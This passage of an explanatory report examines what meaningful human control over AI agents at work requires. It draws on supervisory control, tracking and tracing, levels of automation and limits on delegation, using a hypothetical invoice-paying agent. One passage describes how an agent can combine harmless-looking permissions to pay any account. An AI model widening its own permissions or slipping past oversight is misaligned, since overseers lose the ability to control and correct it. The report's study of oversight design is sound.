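# Human control over AI at work: what meaningful oversight of automated systems requires

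## Tools, machines and AI agents in production

Human control over artificial intelligence (AI) at work is the ability of a firm's people to direct its automated systems, and to correct or stop them when they go wrong. Firms use AI to write software, read medical scans, rank job applicants and pay bills, and they commonly appoint someone to oversee it. The European Union's AI Act requires this for systems it classes as high-risk. But Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

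Concern about human control of automated systems predates AI. Engineers and psychologists have studied the problem for decades in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production, where machines took over tasks and people stayed to monitor them. Much of the vocabulary for AI agents comes from that work.

### Instruments, automation and autonomy

An instrument of production is anything people use to make goods or provide services, such as a lathe, a delivery van, a spreadsheet, or a program that drafts contracts. Nineteenth-century political economists used the term for looms and steam engines, but it can also cover software.

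Automation means giving a machine work that a person did or could do. On a hand lathe, the worker turns a wheel to move the cutting tool. A numerically controlled lathe follows a program of cuts while the worker loads the metal and measures the finished part. The worker no longer steers the tool, but someone wrote every cut into the program beforehand, and anyone who can read it knows where the tool will be at each moment.

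AI systems mostly lack that assurance. An AI system is software that works out from its input what output to produce, such as a prediction, a text, a recommendation or a decision. Most current systems do this by a method derived from training on large amounts of data, not from rules that people wrote. Gaube and colleagues note that the people overseeing such a system have to watch behaviour that is probabilistic and hard to see into, and that its accuracy can drift over time. AI systems also now go from development to use more quickly, which leaves less time to learn how they fail.

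An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a set goal through many steps, choosing its own means and using tools such as software or payments. It combines a model, which is trained to produce text, with a harness, which is ordinary software that turns the model's output into action. *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code* (Kasper, 2026) describes the harness in Microsoft's code editor. The harness gathers the context for a task, such as the request and the relevant files, and passes it to the model. When the model responds with a tool request, such as one to run a program, the harness interprets it, runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. This cycle repeats until the task ends.

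For control, the harness matters as much as the model. A firm that wants an agent never to send money can leave the payment tool out. (An agent with a general command line is a harder case, since that one tool opens the way to many others.)

A system's autonomy is the range of choices it makes without a person deciding each one. The term does not imply free will or moral standing. A thermostat has very little autonomy because it can only turn the heating on or off, while an agent that may write to suppliers and hold or release payments has much more. Autonomy differs from ability because it depends on what people allow the system to do. The same model has more autonomy in a tool that sends replies than in one that only suggests them.

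### Supervisory control

In supervisory control, a person sets goals and watches while a machine carries them out. The engineers William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan developed the idea in the 1960s while studying remotely operated mechanical arms. A radio signal takes more than two and a half seconds to reach the Moon and return, so an operator on Earth steering an arm there by hand would have to move it a little, wait to see the result, and move it again. Ferrell and Sheridan proposed sending the arm a goal instead and letting a computer at the site handle the motions.

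Process plants run on the same principle. Take a chemical reactor whose contents must stay at 180 degrees. The operator types in that figure, the setpoint. A sensor measures the temperature, and a controller compares the reading with the setpoint and adjusts a steam valve. In the simplest scheme the correction is proportional to the error:

valve opening = normal opening + K × (setpoint − measured temperature)

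Suppose the valve normally stands 40% open and K is 2 percentage points per degree. At a reading of 176 degrees, the error is 4 degrees, and the controller opens the valve to 48%. It may repeat this calculation every second, all night, without anyone approving the adjustments.

Sheridan later divided the supervisor's work into five functions, and the reactor's operator performs all of them. The operator plans the batch and then instructs the computer, entering the setpoint and the limits at which an alarm should sound. During the run the operator monitors the readings. If the temperature climbs while the valve is closing, something is wrong with the valve or the sensor, and the operator intervenes by switching to manual control. Afterwards the operator learns from the run, perhaps that this product needs a lower setpoint. Plants with dangerous contents usually add an automatic trip that shuts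 the process down past a fixed limit, because their designers do not want safety to depend on one person noticing a problem in time.

Human oversight of an automatic controller works under rather favourable conditions. The operator can see a number that shows how the process is doing and knows what it should be. Trouble often takes minutes to develop. The controller's whole rule fits on one line. An operator who takes over can turn a valve and see the effect on the same dial. Supervisors of AI agents seldom have all of these advantages, and some have none.

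### In, on and out of the loop

The loop in these expressions is the cycle in which a system takes in information, chooses an action and carries it out. The expressions differ in the person's position relative to that cycle.

A human in the loop must act before the system's choice takes effect. Google's programmers work this way with much of their code. In April 2026, the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that engineers had to approve that code before it was added.

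A human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself, and the human can step in. The reactor operator is on the loop because the valve moves even if the operator does nothing. In Google's arrangement, by contrast, the change goes ahead only if a person approves it.

A human out of the loop takes no part in an individual decision before or while it is made. When a bank's fraud filter declines a card in a shop, it does so in a fraction of a second, and no bank employee sees it happen. Staff may learn of it when the customer calls, or from a monthly count of false alarms.

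Researchers have divided these positions into finer levels of automation. Even the rough version needs some care, because it describes a person's role but not how well they perform it. Someone who approves every change without reading it is still in the loop, but they only delay the change and sign it. A firm can also use different positions within one system, for example by issuing small refunds automatically and holding large ones for a person to review.

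People who don't make the individual decisions can still oversee the system. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three layers of oversight, using examples from medicine. In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects an error in an AI-written report on one patient. In systemic oversight, a designer checks many cases for signs that the system's accuracy is drifting, and may retrain it. In compliance oversight, a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to require such retraining. The bank's fraud team takes no part in declining individual cards, but it could still find from the monthly figures that the filter refuses too many honest customers, and loosen it.

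### Delegation in late 2026

AI wrote large quantities of the code for a new version of the programming tool Bun in the language Rust. Willison (2026) describes how a change that adds over a million lines can be reviewed. The project relied on adversarial review of the code and a test suite with a million assertions (statements about what the program must do, which a computer can check). When something went wrong, engineers fixed the process that generated the code rather than the code itself. The engineer on such a project has become a supervisor in Sheridan's sense. Bun's developer works at the AI company Anthropic, whose coding tool had been running on the new version for nearly a month by early July, and barely anyone noticed. The AI's work cost an estimated $165,000.

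Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. It also reports that some components of that work are automated while humans remain involved. By late November, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help scientists build their successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The statements are compatible, since AI can contribute a great deal to work that a person still steers. But "involved" could describe an engineer who types one sentence of direction or one who works through the whole problem.

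These are leading technology companies working on their own software, and other firms may rely on AI less. EconoTimes compares Google's 75% with a survey by the company Sonar of 1,149 people who write code or manage those who do. Respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. The two figures measure different things, and neither gives the share for the industry. Code is also unusually convenient to delegate because, unlike most office work, it can be run and tested automatically.

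### An agent that pays invoices

An imaginary wholesaler buys from several hundred suppliers and receives 2,000 invoices a day. An AI agent compares each invoice with the purchase order and the warehouse's record of the delivery, and pays if all three agree. Often they disagree in some small way because the supplier has delivered in two parts, added a freight charge or changed banks. The agent then chooses whether to search old emails, write to the supplier, hold the invoice, reject it or pay anyway. A conventional program would stop at the mismatch and leave the invoice for a clerk. The firm bought the agent so that few invoices would need a clerk.

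The agent gets 1% of its decisions wrong, which is 20 a day, or 100 in a five-day week. Nothing visible distinguishes these from the week's 9,900 sound decisions. Sometimes the agent pays a duplicate invoice with a new number, pays for pallets that never arrived, or sends money to a fraudster's account because of a forged letter. Other times it refuses an honest bill. The refusals tend to come to light because unpaid suppliers call, but a supplier who has been paid twice has less reason to.

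Two employees oversee the agent. They can look at any invoice, reverse a decision that has not yet gone to the bank, and ask for the agent to be paused. Human oversight means this kind of assigned work, monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce the risks of its use. Gaube and colleagues insist that oversight does not arise by accident and that the people who do it need a designated role and training for it. The researchers would judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. In principle, the wholesaler can test this by checking how many of the 20 wrong decisions a day the two employees stop or repair, and whether those are the expensive ones, rather than by counting their hours at the screen.

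Other people also have a stake. The reviewers' manager decides how much of their day they spend on the agent, and answers for the number of invoices the department clears. The owners bought the system to save on wages and bear the loss when it pays a fraudster. The suppliers have no access to the agent, though a small one may be unable to pay its own staff if a bill is held past the end of the month. The software's developer probably knows more than anyone about how the agent fails in general, but almost nothing about this wholesaler's suppliers, and its updates could change the agent's behaviour overnight for every customer.

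The wholesaler formally has human oversight, with two named employees, a screen and a way to ask for a pause. What must be true for its staff to control the system rather than just be present while it runs?

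## What makes human control meaningful

The wholesaler's staff would need what researchers call meaningful human control. People have this control over a system when its behaviour responds to human reasons and traces back to people who understand the system and their responsibility for it. The phrase comes from a debate about weapons, and philosophers later supplied most of the definition.

### From weapons to offices

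In March 2013 a British defence minister assured parliament that weapons would always be under human control. Two years earlier, his ministry had written that letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors would be only a small technical step and could be legal. *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law, contrasts the two statements. Somebody always sets some limits for a mission in advance, so if that is enough to count as human control, a promise of human control doesn't rule anything out.

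The group asked instead for "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and listed minimum requirements. The operator needs adequate information about the target and the likely effects, and must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

Many governments preferred "meaningful human control" to a ban on autonomous weapons. In *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024) give three reasons: the phrase allowed for some autonomous functions, people without technical training could understand it, and diplomats no longer had to agree on a definition of autonomy. The United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons has since moved to "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood (2026), a philosopher who defends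 some uses of these weapons, thinks the group probably did so because some states found the older phrase too political.

Outside the military, researchers now use the phrase "meaningful human control" for automated cars, surgical robots, medical diagnosis, hiring and social media moderation. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, extend it to systems that assist judges, and *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adapts it to scientific research. The worry that a soldier will press "fire" whenever a computer suggests it applies almost unchanged to an office worker who clicks "approve" whenever a box turns green.

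### Tracking and tracing

The most influential definition comes from *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018). The paper builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their actions. In that theory, a person controls an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see every reason to go out and help a stranger in the street, yet stay indoors because the phobia stops them from acting on those reasons. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the decision, because they chose to rely on the coin.

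Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and turn the two conditions into requirements for the machine and the people around it.

The first condition, tracking, is that the system responds to the human reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The test concerns what the system would do if the facts were different. For the invoice agent, it might look like this:

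- If the goods had arrived and the price was right, the agent would pay.
- If the goods had not arrived, the agent would not pay.

Both statements have to hold over a wide range of situations, including ones that did not come up this week. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies without fail. It was detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves in its training pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. An invoice agent could go wrong in the same way. If long-standing suppliers have nearly always billed honestly, the agent might be paying invoices based on the supplier's name. The wholesaler can test for this by taking a sound invoice, removing two pallets from the delivery record and running it again. The agent's decision should change in that case, but not if the wholesaler alters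 only the letterhead.

Tracking need not be perfect, and how much is enough depends on the purpose. A firm can also improve tracking by changing the system's surroundings instead of its software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention separate lanes for automated cars that can't deal safely with cyclists. The wholesaler could accept new bank details only by telephone, through a named clerk, so that the agent never has to judge whether a letter is forged.

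*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes proximal reasons, which bear on the action at hand, from distal ones, such as plans, values and the duties of a role. Distal reasons are harder to build into a system. A self-driving car may slow for every pedestrian but still not follow its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Likewise, a wholesaler's AI agent could handle each disputed invoice correctly but, over a year, exhaust the patience of the suppliers the wholesaler most wants to keep.

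The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in the system's design or use must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person, who need not be the system's operator, must also recognize that others may rightly hold them accountable for those effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving, in which responsibility for a crash traces back to an earlier decision to drink.

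Two people cannot satisfy the tracing condition by each meeting half of it. Suppose the software's developer knows that the agent misses duplicate invoices with new numbers, but regards catching them as the customer's job. The wholesaler's finance manager accepts that job but believes the agent catches every duplicate. Neither person both knows about the flaw and accepts responsibility for dealing with it, so tracing fails. Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

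The wholesaler cannot infer from the agent's 99% success rate that tracking holds. Tracing requires somebody who knows enough about both the suppliers and the software, and putting two names on an organisation chart does not guarantee that.

### Four properties for designers

An engineer can't do much with an instruction to "track the relevant reasons". In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) propose four properties that a designer can work on. Their group of engineers, designers and philosophers developed these by brainstorming from the two conditions, not by running experiments. One of their examples is a hiring system in which applicants answer set questions on video, software scores their words, voices and facial expressions, and the employer interviews those who score above a threshold. Neither the applicants nor the employer gets an explanation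 of the scores.

The first property is an explicit definition of the situations in which the system should operate, which may be fewer than those in which it can. For example, the wholesaler may forbid the invoice agent to pay bills that are the subject of a lawsuit, even if the agent is able to pay them.

Second, the people and the software need compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. In hiring, "competence" can mean different things to the employer, to the applicant and in the software's scoring. At the wholesaler, the word "delivered" could cause a similar problem. If the warehouse records a delivery when the lorry arrives, and the agent treats that record as proof that someone counted the pallets, the agent will pay for any missing goods even though it followed its instructions exactly.

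The third property concerns the people who are supposed to step in. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule from earlier work on human–machine systems, which can be written as an inequality:

ability to control ≥ authority to control ≥ responsibility

A reviewer might have the authority to reverse any of the day's 2,000 invoice decisions but only enough time to examine 60, or 3%, of them. If her manager blames her for every bad payment, her responsibility exceeds her ability to check the decisions, and giving her more authority would not help. The same is true of a hiring manager who has the final say but merely signs off on the software's recommendations.

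The fourth property links the system's actions to human decisions. Whoever makes a decision with moral consequences should know at the time that they are responsible for it, even if software will carry it out. After a bad outcome, an investigator should be able to identify the decisions that led to it, which requires a log. If the agent pays a forged invoice, the wholesaler should be able to find out who allowed payments of that size without review, and when. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this property may be stricter than tracing as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven first proposed it. The stricter version seems right for a firm, because a person's unrecorded understanding is hard to check after they have left.

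### Three hard cases

A clerk who must approve each of an agent's payments, and approves them all, would pass a forged invoice as readily as a real one. Tracking therefore fails at the approval step, and the agent and clerk together respond to reasons no better than the agent alone. The system may still satisfy the tracing condition if the manager who installed the agent knows its weak points and accepts responsibility for them, but the clerk adds nothing to human control. Probably more often, the manager relies on the clerk while the clerk relies on the agent, so both conditions fail even though a person has authorised every payment.

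In another case, an agent passed careful tests before its launch, but the firm has since moved the reviewers to other work and nobody reads the logs. On the first day both conditions can hold, because the agent responds as intended and the engineer who set it up understands it. But for Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, tracing requires that the chain always include people who are able and motivated to prevent unwanted outcomes, not just someone to blame. Once the engineer leaves or stops checking, there is no such person, so tracing fails first, even though the results may still be excellent. Tracking may fail months later, when a large supplier changes its billing format, and the firm has no one to notice.

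In the last case, a manager wants the firm's cash balance to look healthier at the end of the quarter. He tells the reviewer to have the agent query small suppliers' invoices on trivial grounds, which delays payment until the following week. The reviewer understands the agent, checks every case and knows what she is doing. This meets both conditions of the 2018 account. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends, giving the example of a commander who knowingly uses an unsuitable weapon in an unlawful attack. The commander's control is part of what makes the commander culpable.

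One could argue that a supplier's claim to be paid on time is a relevant reason, in which case tracking fails after all. The definition allows this reading because it requires a response to the *relevant* reasons, and deciding which those are is a moral judgement that people can dispute even when they agree on how the agent behaves.

### Reliability, prediction and the off switch

A system can be reliable without being under meaningful control. Suppose that 1,980 of the day's 2,000 invoices should be paid. A program that paid every invoice would be right 99% of the time, like the wholesaler's agent, but it would not respond to any reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accordingly argue that being efficient or achieving worthy goals is not enough to put a system under meaningful control. Abbink and colleagues, however, warn against overrating control, since machines can be faster and more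 accurate than people and an automated car does not drive drunk. A firm might reasonably give up some control in return for fewer errors, provided it knows it is doing so.

A person can predict what a system will do without being able to control it. An accountant may know from experience that the agent will pay a batch of duplicates at the end of the month, but have no authority to prevent it. A person can also control an action without foreseeing its details. Wood gives the example of a soldier throwing a grenade, who can't say where each fragment will land but decides whether, when and where to throw it, knowing roughly what it may do.

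A firm can assign oversight and still have no control, as the clerk who approves everything shows. A kill switch can also fail to provide control. *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons* (Holland Michel, 2026) criticizes the kill switch that its owner will never use. Even people who are willing to use a switch have to notice a reason to, and the switch itself is crude. Pausing the invoice agent stops the 1,980 sound decisions along with the 20 bad ones, and it doesn't correct the instructions that produced the bad ones.

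### Control during the action or before it

The sharpest disagreement is over when a person must make the decision. Article 36 wanted a person to start each attack, and wrote that setting the parameters of a mission was by itself "clearly not sufficient". Other critics of autonomous weapons have also demanded a human decision close in time to every use of force. They argue that a person who sets limits in advance can't weigh circumstances that have not yet arisen.

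Wood calls the strictest version of this demand a ban in disguise, because no fully autonomous system could ever satisfy it. The demand would also forbid missile defences that militaries have used for decades and that must act faster than a person can. He thinks people can control a weapon entirely through choices made beforehand, as long as they set the rules it follows. His example is an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machines. A competent operator keeps it away from farms and building sites, or uses it at night when civilian machines are idle.

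Wood makes the same objection to the tracking condition, using the example of a smart thermostat that learns what its owner finds comfortable. A colleague who falls ill in the cold visits while the owner is wearing a thick sweater, so the thermostat lowers the temperature. It has not responded to a strong moral reason to keep the room warm, but Wood thinks the owner still controls it and has just forgotten a duty to the guest.

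Wood's argument is persuasive for a thermostat, but it depends on an operator who knows the system well enough to foresee its range of outcomes, and Wood excludes systems that keep learning while in use. An agent that can write to hundreds of suppliers in its own words has a much wider range of outcomes than a heating system, and an update from its developer may change its behaviour after the wholesaler has set the limits. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take a middle position. They accept that nobody needs to make a decision at the moment of action, but doubt that following an official procedure is enough, because the people who sign it may not understand the machine.

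Wood also distinguishes between systems that extend a person's will, by carrying out what the person has already decided, and systems that invite people to hand over their judgement. He counts many decision-support systems among the second kind, since the machine recommends first and the person then tends to go along. By that reasoning, a manager who sets tight limits on an AI agent and lets it run may have more control over payments than a clerk who approves each one on the agent's advice.

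Baum and colleagues apply the dispute to AI agents, using the example of an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. If she reviews each action, the agent needs her permission for everything it does, and she loses the time it was meant to save. If she looks only at monthly patterns, she may learn of a breach of confidence long after it happened. They propose that she first write a "normative agenda" that sets out rules, values and when the agent must refer a matter to her. The agent works within this agenda, and she later inspects what it did and revises the agenda.

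Delegating to an AI agent takes more writing than delegating to an employee. A new secretary picks up an office's unstated priorities from colleagues, and the manager can ask whether he sees why something matters. Baum and colleagues argue that neither channel is reliably available with an AI agent, so people have to spell out the distal reasons in advance. Whether managers can do this well enough is an empirical question.

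At the wholesaler, an agenda might let the agent pay matching invoices up to $5,000, forbid it to pay suppliers in a legal dispute, and send every change of bank details to a reviewer. Limits set in advance would govern most payments, and a person would decide some of them one by one. The two sides' demands are compatible in such an arrangement, but someone must choose which decisions to reserve for a person. Article 36 was writing about killing, where nobody can correct a mistake. A $40 freight charge hardly needs the same treatment, but a transfer to a new foreign account might, because the bank may be unable to get the money back.

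### The objection that the phrase is too vague

In 2014 UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noticed that people were repeating the phrase "meaningful human control" without saying whether they meant control over the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. A firm's policy can be unclear in the same way. "Meaningful human control of payments" might refer to single invoices, the AI agent's settings or the decision to use an agent at all.

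Holland Michel argues that meaningful control has become harder to define as the term has been used. To some negotiators it implies a hand on the trigger, while to others an engineer exercises some of it by writing targeting code long before a battle. He would replace "meaningful" with "mindful", so that the person in control must be present, conscious and undistracted. Liu and Xu also find no universally accepted definition, though they report broad agreement on the ideal.

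The phrase's looseness can be defended as useful in diplomacy, because it gave states with different views a common language. Abbink and colleagues recall that early supporters saw the phrase as an approach to the problem, not its solution. But that looseness does not help a manager who has to decide what two reviewers should do.

A more practical reply to the charge of vagueness is to specify what the human must do. PRIO's *What kinds of human involvement are necessary* reports that the philosopher Jovana Davidovic, who finds most calls for meaningful control vague, wants policies to separate the purposes, types and targets of human involvement. The wholesaler's policy might then require a reviewer to telephone the supplier before approving any new bank account, in order to stop fraud. An auditor can check whether the reviewer made the call. Tracking and tracing also help by ruling out some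 cases, such as the clerk who approves everything, since being present is not enough to meet those conditions.

"Mindful" is not obviously clearer, and it leaves out the power to intervene. A reviewer may be fully attentive but have no authority to stop a payment. The objection therefore holds when a policy or contract uses the phrase alone, but is much weaker once the firm has named the people, decisions and reasons involved. "Relevant" and "sufficient" will still need judgement in each setting. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect this, and suggest that a care robot should respond more to a person's distress than a shop robot should.

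### When reasons conflict inside a firm

The 2018 definition requires an automated system to respond to human reasons but does not specify whose. For automated cars, traffic law settles much of this question. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect such a car to obey the law rather than its driver's personal interpretation of it. Contract and employment law also settle whose reasons count in some of a firm's decisions, but they leave many others open.

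Suppose the wholesaler's contracts allow it to pay within 60 days. Its owners want the agent to wait until the last day because the money earns interest until then. A small supplier would like to be paid in the first week. The reviewers, who take the calls from unpaid suppliers, would also prefer earlier payment, and they want enough time to check the difficult cases. The shops that buy from the wholesaler need full shelves, so they suffer if a supplier gives up and stops delivering. An agent that pays on day 60 tracks the owners' reasons perfectly but hardly tracks the supplier's at all.

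Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues find the same difficulty in hiring. An employer may want more applicants and less discrimination, while applicants want a say in how they present themselves. The researchers recommend involving the people affected in defining where and how the system should operate. That would expose the conflict early, but it doesn't determine who prevails. Where the law doesn't settle the matter, whoever sets the agent's limits usually decides, and in most firms that is a manager acting for the owners.

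## Controlling an instrument and controlling its autonomy

A clerk who approves payments made by the wholesaler's invoice agent has operative control, which means deciding or directing a system's individual actions. A manager who sets the agent's limits has control of delegation, which means setting, watching, narrowing and withdrawing the range of choices left to the system. Both terms are this report's own, but the distinction is familiar. In *A new control problem?*, the philosopher Sven Nyholm (2022) contrasts a driver, who controls a car directly by turning the wheel, with a passenger, who controls it indirectly by telling a chauffeur where to go.

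In law, too, "control" has more than one meaning. In *Controlling Humans and Machines*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2016) distinguishes commandeering something, which implies total authority over it, from merely checking it. Two international treaties require drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times. When states amended one of them to allow for automated driving, they accepted systems that the driver can override or switch off. Smith also distinguishes being able to control something from actually controlling it.

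### What a delegation contains

A delegation sets a goal, the means the system may use, the resources it may spend, how long the permission lasts and what the system must report. For example, the wholesaler's manager might tell the agent to pay valid invoices by their due dates. It may read orders and delivery records, write to suppliers, and pay bank accounts already on file. It may pay up to $5,000 on one invoice, and up to $50,000 a day on invoices that don't match their orders. At noon each day it must list the invoices it is holding, and it must report any new bank details at once. The permission ends on Friday evening unless the manager renews it, and the manager can withdraw it sooner by cancelling the agent's access to the bank.

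The daily total does a lot of the work. If 100 invoices a day fail to match, the $5,000 limit alone would let the agent pay out $500,000 a day on doubtful bills. In general:

largest possible loss = amount the system can commit per day × days until something stops it

If the agent can pay out up to $50,000 on such bills each working day and the manager checks only on Fridays, it can pay out at most $250,000 between checks. The manager can reduce that amount by lowering the daily limit or checking more often, without reviewing each payment.

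Nyholm lists five aspects of control: whether a thing follows a person's values or instructions, how well the person understands it, whether they can monitor it, how precisely they can intervene, and whether they can change or stop it. These aspects may be divided among different people. At the wholesaler, the reviewers monitor the agent, the manager can stop it, and the software's developer understands it best. It may therefore take three people in two companies to notice a fault, explain it and stop it.

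### Levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed a scale of ten levels for dividing a decision between a person and a computer. They were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, but researchers in many other fields took up the scale. In a common later wording, the computer:

1. gives no help, so the person does everything
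2. offers a full set of options
3. narrows the options to a few
4. suggests one option
5. carries out its suggestion if the person approves
6. gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion, then acts
7. acts, then tells the person
8. acts, and tells the person only if asked
9. acts, and itself selects whether to tell the person
10. acts without regard to the person

At the wholesaler, a payment to a new bank account is at level 5, and an ordinary payment is at level 7 or 8. The reviewer is in the loop at level 5 and on the loop at level 6. If she is at lunch, a level 5 payment waits for her approval, but a level 6 payment goes out without it.

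In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the scale by dividing a system's work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each function can have its own level of automation. The invoice agent acquires information when it fetches the order and delivery record, analyses it by comparing them, selects "pay" or "hold", and carries out a decision to pay by sending the transfer. The researchers wanted designers to choose the levels mainly by their effects on people, including workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and then to consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its errors are.

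This division shows how much of a decision can be automated before a human approves it. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), Tony Bader, a company executive, describes a recruiter who reviews an AI-written shortlist and makes the final choice, after software has ranked the candidates and left most of them out. The firm has kept a person for the last of the four functions and automated much of the other three. Bader recommends that firms record what a system ranked, filtered or set as the default, as well as who approved the decision.

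Researchers disagree about how useful the levels are. Smith notes that the Defense Science Board, which advises the American military, rejected them and preferred to treat people as parts of the whole system. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, think the models may not describe what operators do in complex systems. The levels still work reasonably well for describing one decision at a time, but an agent's work raises four issues they don't cover.

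### What the levels miss in an agent

One is the length of the task. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the company analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its agent for writing software. Each instruction from a user set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. A user who approves a plan is at level 5 for the plan, but the agent may then be at level 7 or 8 for every step. Small error rates also add up. If each step has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one error in *n* steps is:

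1 − 0.99ⁿ

If an agent has a 1% chance of error at each step and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is about 10% over ten steps and 63% over 100. Real errors are not independent, since an agent may notice and repair a mistake or build further mistakes on it, but the calculation shows why a level assigned to a single step is a poor guide to the whole task.

The levels also leave out whether an action can be reversed. An agent that drafts a letter and an agent that transfers money can both be at level 7, although only the draft is easy to undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions on its public programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. In a sample of nearly a million actions, that would be about 8,000.

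The scale also assumes that somebody already needs to make a decision, so it doesn't measure initiative. An agent with permission to "keep suppliers happy" might start negotiating payment terms when nobody at the wholesaler had thought of doing so. A reviewer who sees only the resulting contract has not reviewed the agent's decision to negotiate.

Some agents can widen their own permissions. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) includes them in a scale that ranks systems by how much control the model has over the program. At the bottom, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between two paths, picks a tool and its settings, and controls which steps to take and when to finish. At the top, it writes and runs new code. Below the top level, developers determine which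 functions exist, so they can block a dangerous one in advance.

Widening permissions doesn't require rewriting a program. Suppose the wholesaler lets the agent correct suppliers' records and pay any bank account on file. The agent can then add a new account and pay it, so two permissions that look harmless separately let it pay anybody.

### The argument for controlling the range of choice

The reasoning behind control of delegation has four steps:

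1. An instrument's effects follow from its user's directions.
2. An autonomous system chooses means that its user did not foresee.
3. Directing such a system is therefore not enough to control its effects.
4. People must therefore control its range of choices as well.

The claim about instruments is only roughly true, since saws jam and old programs have bugs. Most instruments are controllable because a user can learn how they behave and correct them in time. Nyholm calls control robust if it lasts through a wide range of conditions, as a skilled driver's does in rain as well as sunshine. Step 1 therefore applies to a familiar instrument working at a speed its user can follow, and it can fail even for software that contains no AI.

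Step 2 has better evidence. In Anthropic's study of coding sessions, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. An AI model classified the decisions from the transcripts, and coding may not resemble other work. Users may also have expected means they didn't choose, since an experienced engineer can often guess which files the agent will change.

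Wood, the philosopher who defends control through limits set beforehand, would object to the word "chooses" because he thinks current systems execute processes and do not make decisions in any meaningful sense. But the argument depends only on the weaker claim that the user's instruction leaves several courses of action open and the system's own processing determines which one it takes.

A firm could avoid the problem in step 3 by requiring approval for every action, so that a person directs the system throughout and no unforeseen means takes effect. But the firm would then give up much of what it bought the system for. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect that under such an arrangement the person would approve actions without properly reviewing them, or the arrangement would lose out to a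 less safe competitor. Step 3 therefore needs a condition: directing each action is not enough if the firm also wants the system to work through long tasks by itself.

Step 4 follows, but limits only contain the damage. An agent that stays within every limit may still pay the wrong supplier $4,900. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that operations that are safe individually can be harmful in combination, as with the supplier records. So the wholesaler still needs someone to examine samples of the agent's decisions.

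### Wiener on the speed of machines

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, gave a reason for advance control that applies even to machines that don't choose anything. In a 1960 article in *Science*, he argued that people may lose control of a machine simply because they are slower than it is, just as a driver with good brakes still hits the wall if he reacts too late. Wiener thought this could happen even with a machine people can understand, because they may work out what it is doing only after it has finished. He concluded, in a passage Nyholm quotes, that people who can't interfere effectively with a machine had better be sure that its purpose is the one they want.

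It is hard to be sure that a machine has the right purpose, so before starting it, a firm can also set limits that a second machine enforces at the same speed. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point about nuclear reactors, where tightly restricted automatic tools handle the fast parts and people keep control of the whole. They believe few real tasks need superhuman speed. Share trading is an exception, at least for firms that compete on speed.

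### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because a program kept sending orders to buy and sell shares for about 45 minutes. The United States Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, described what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

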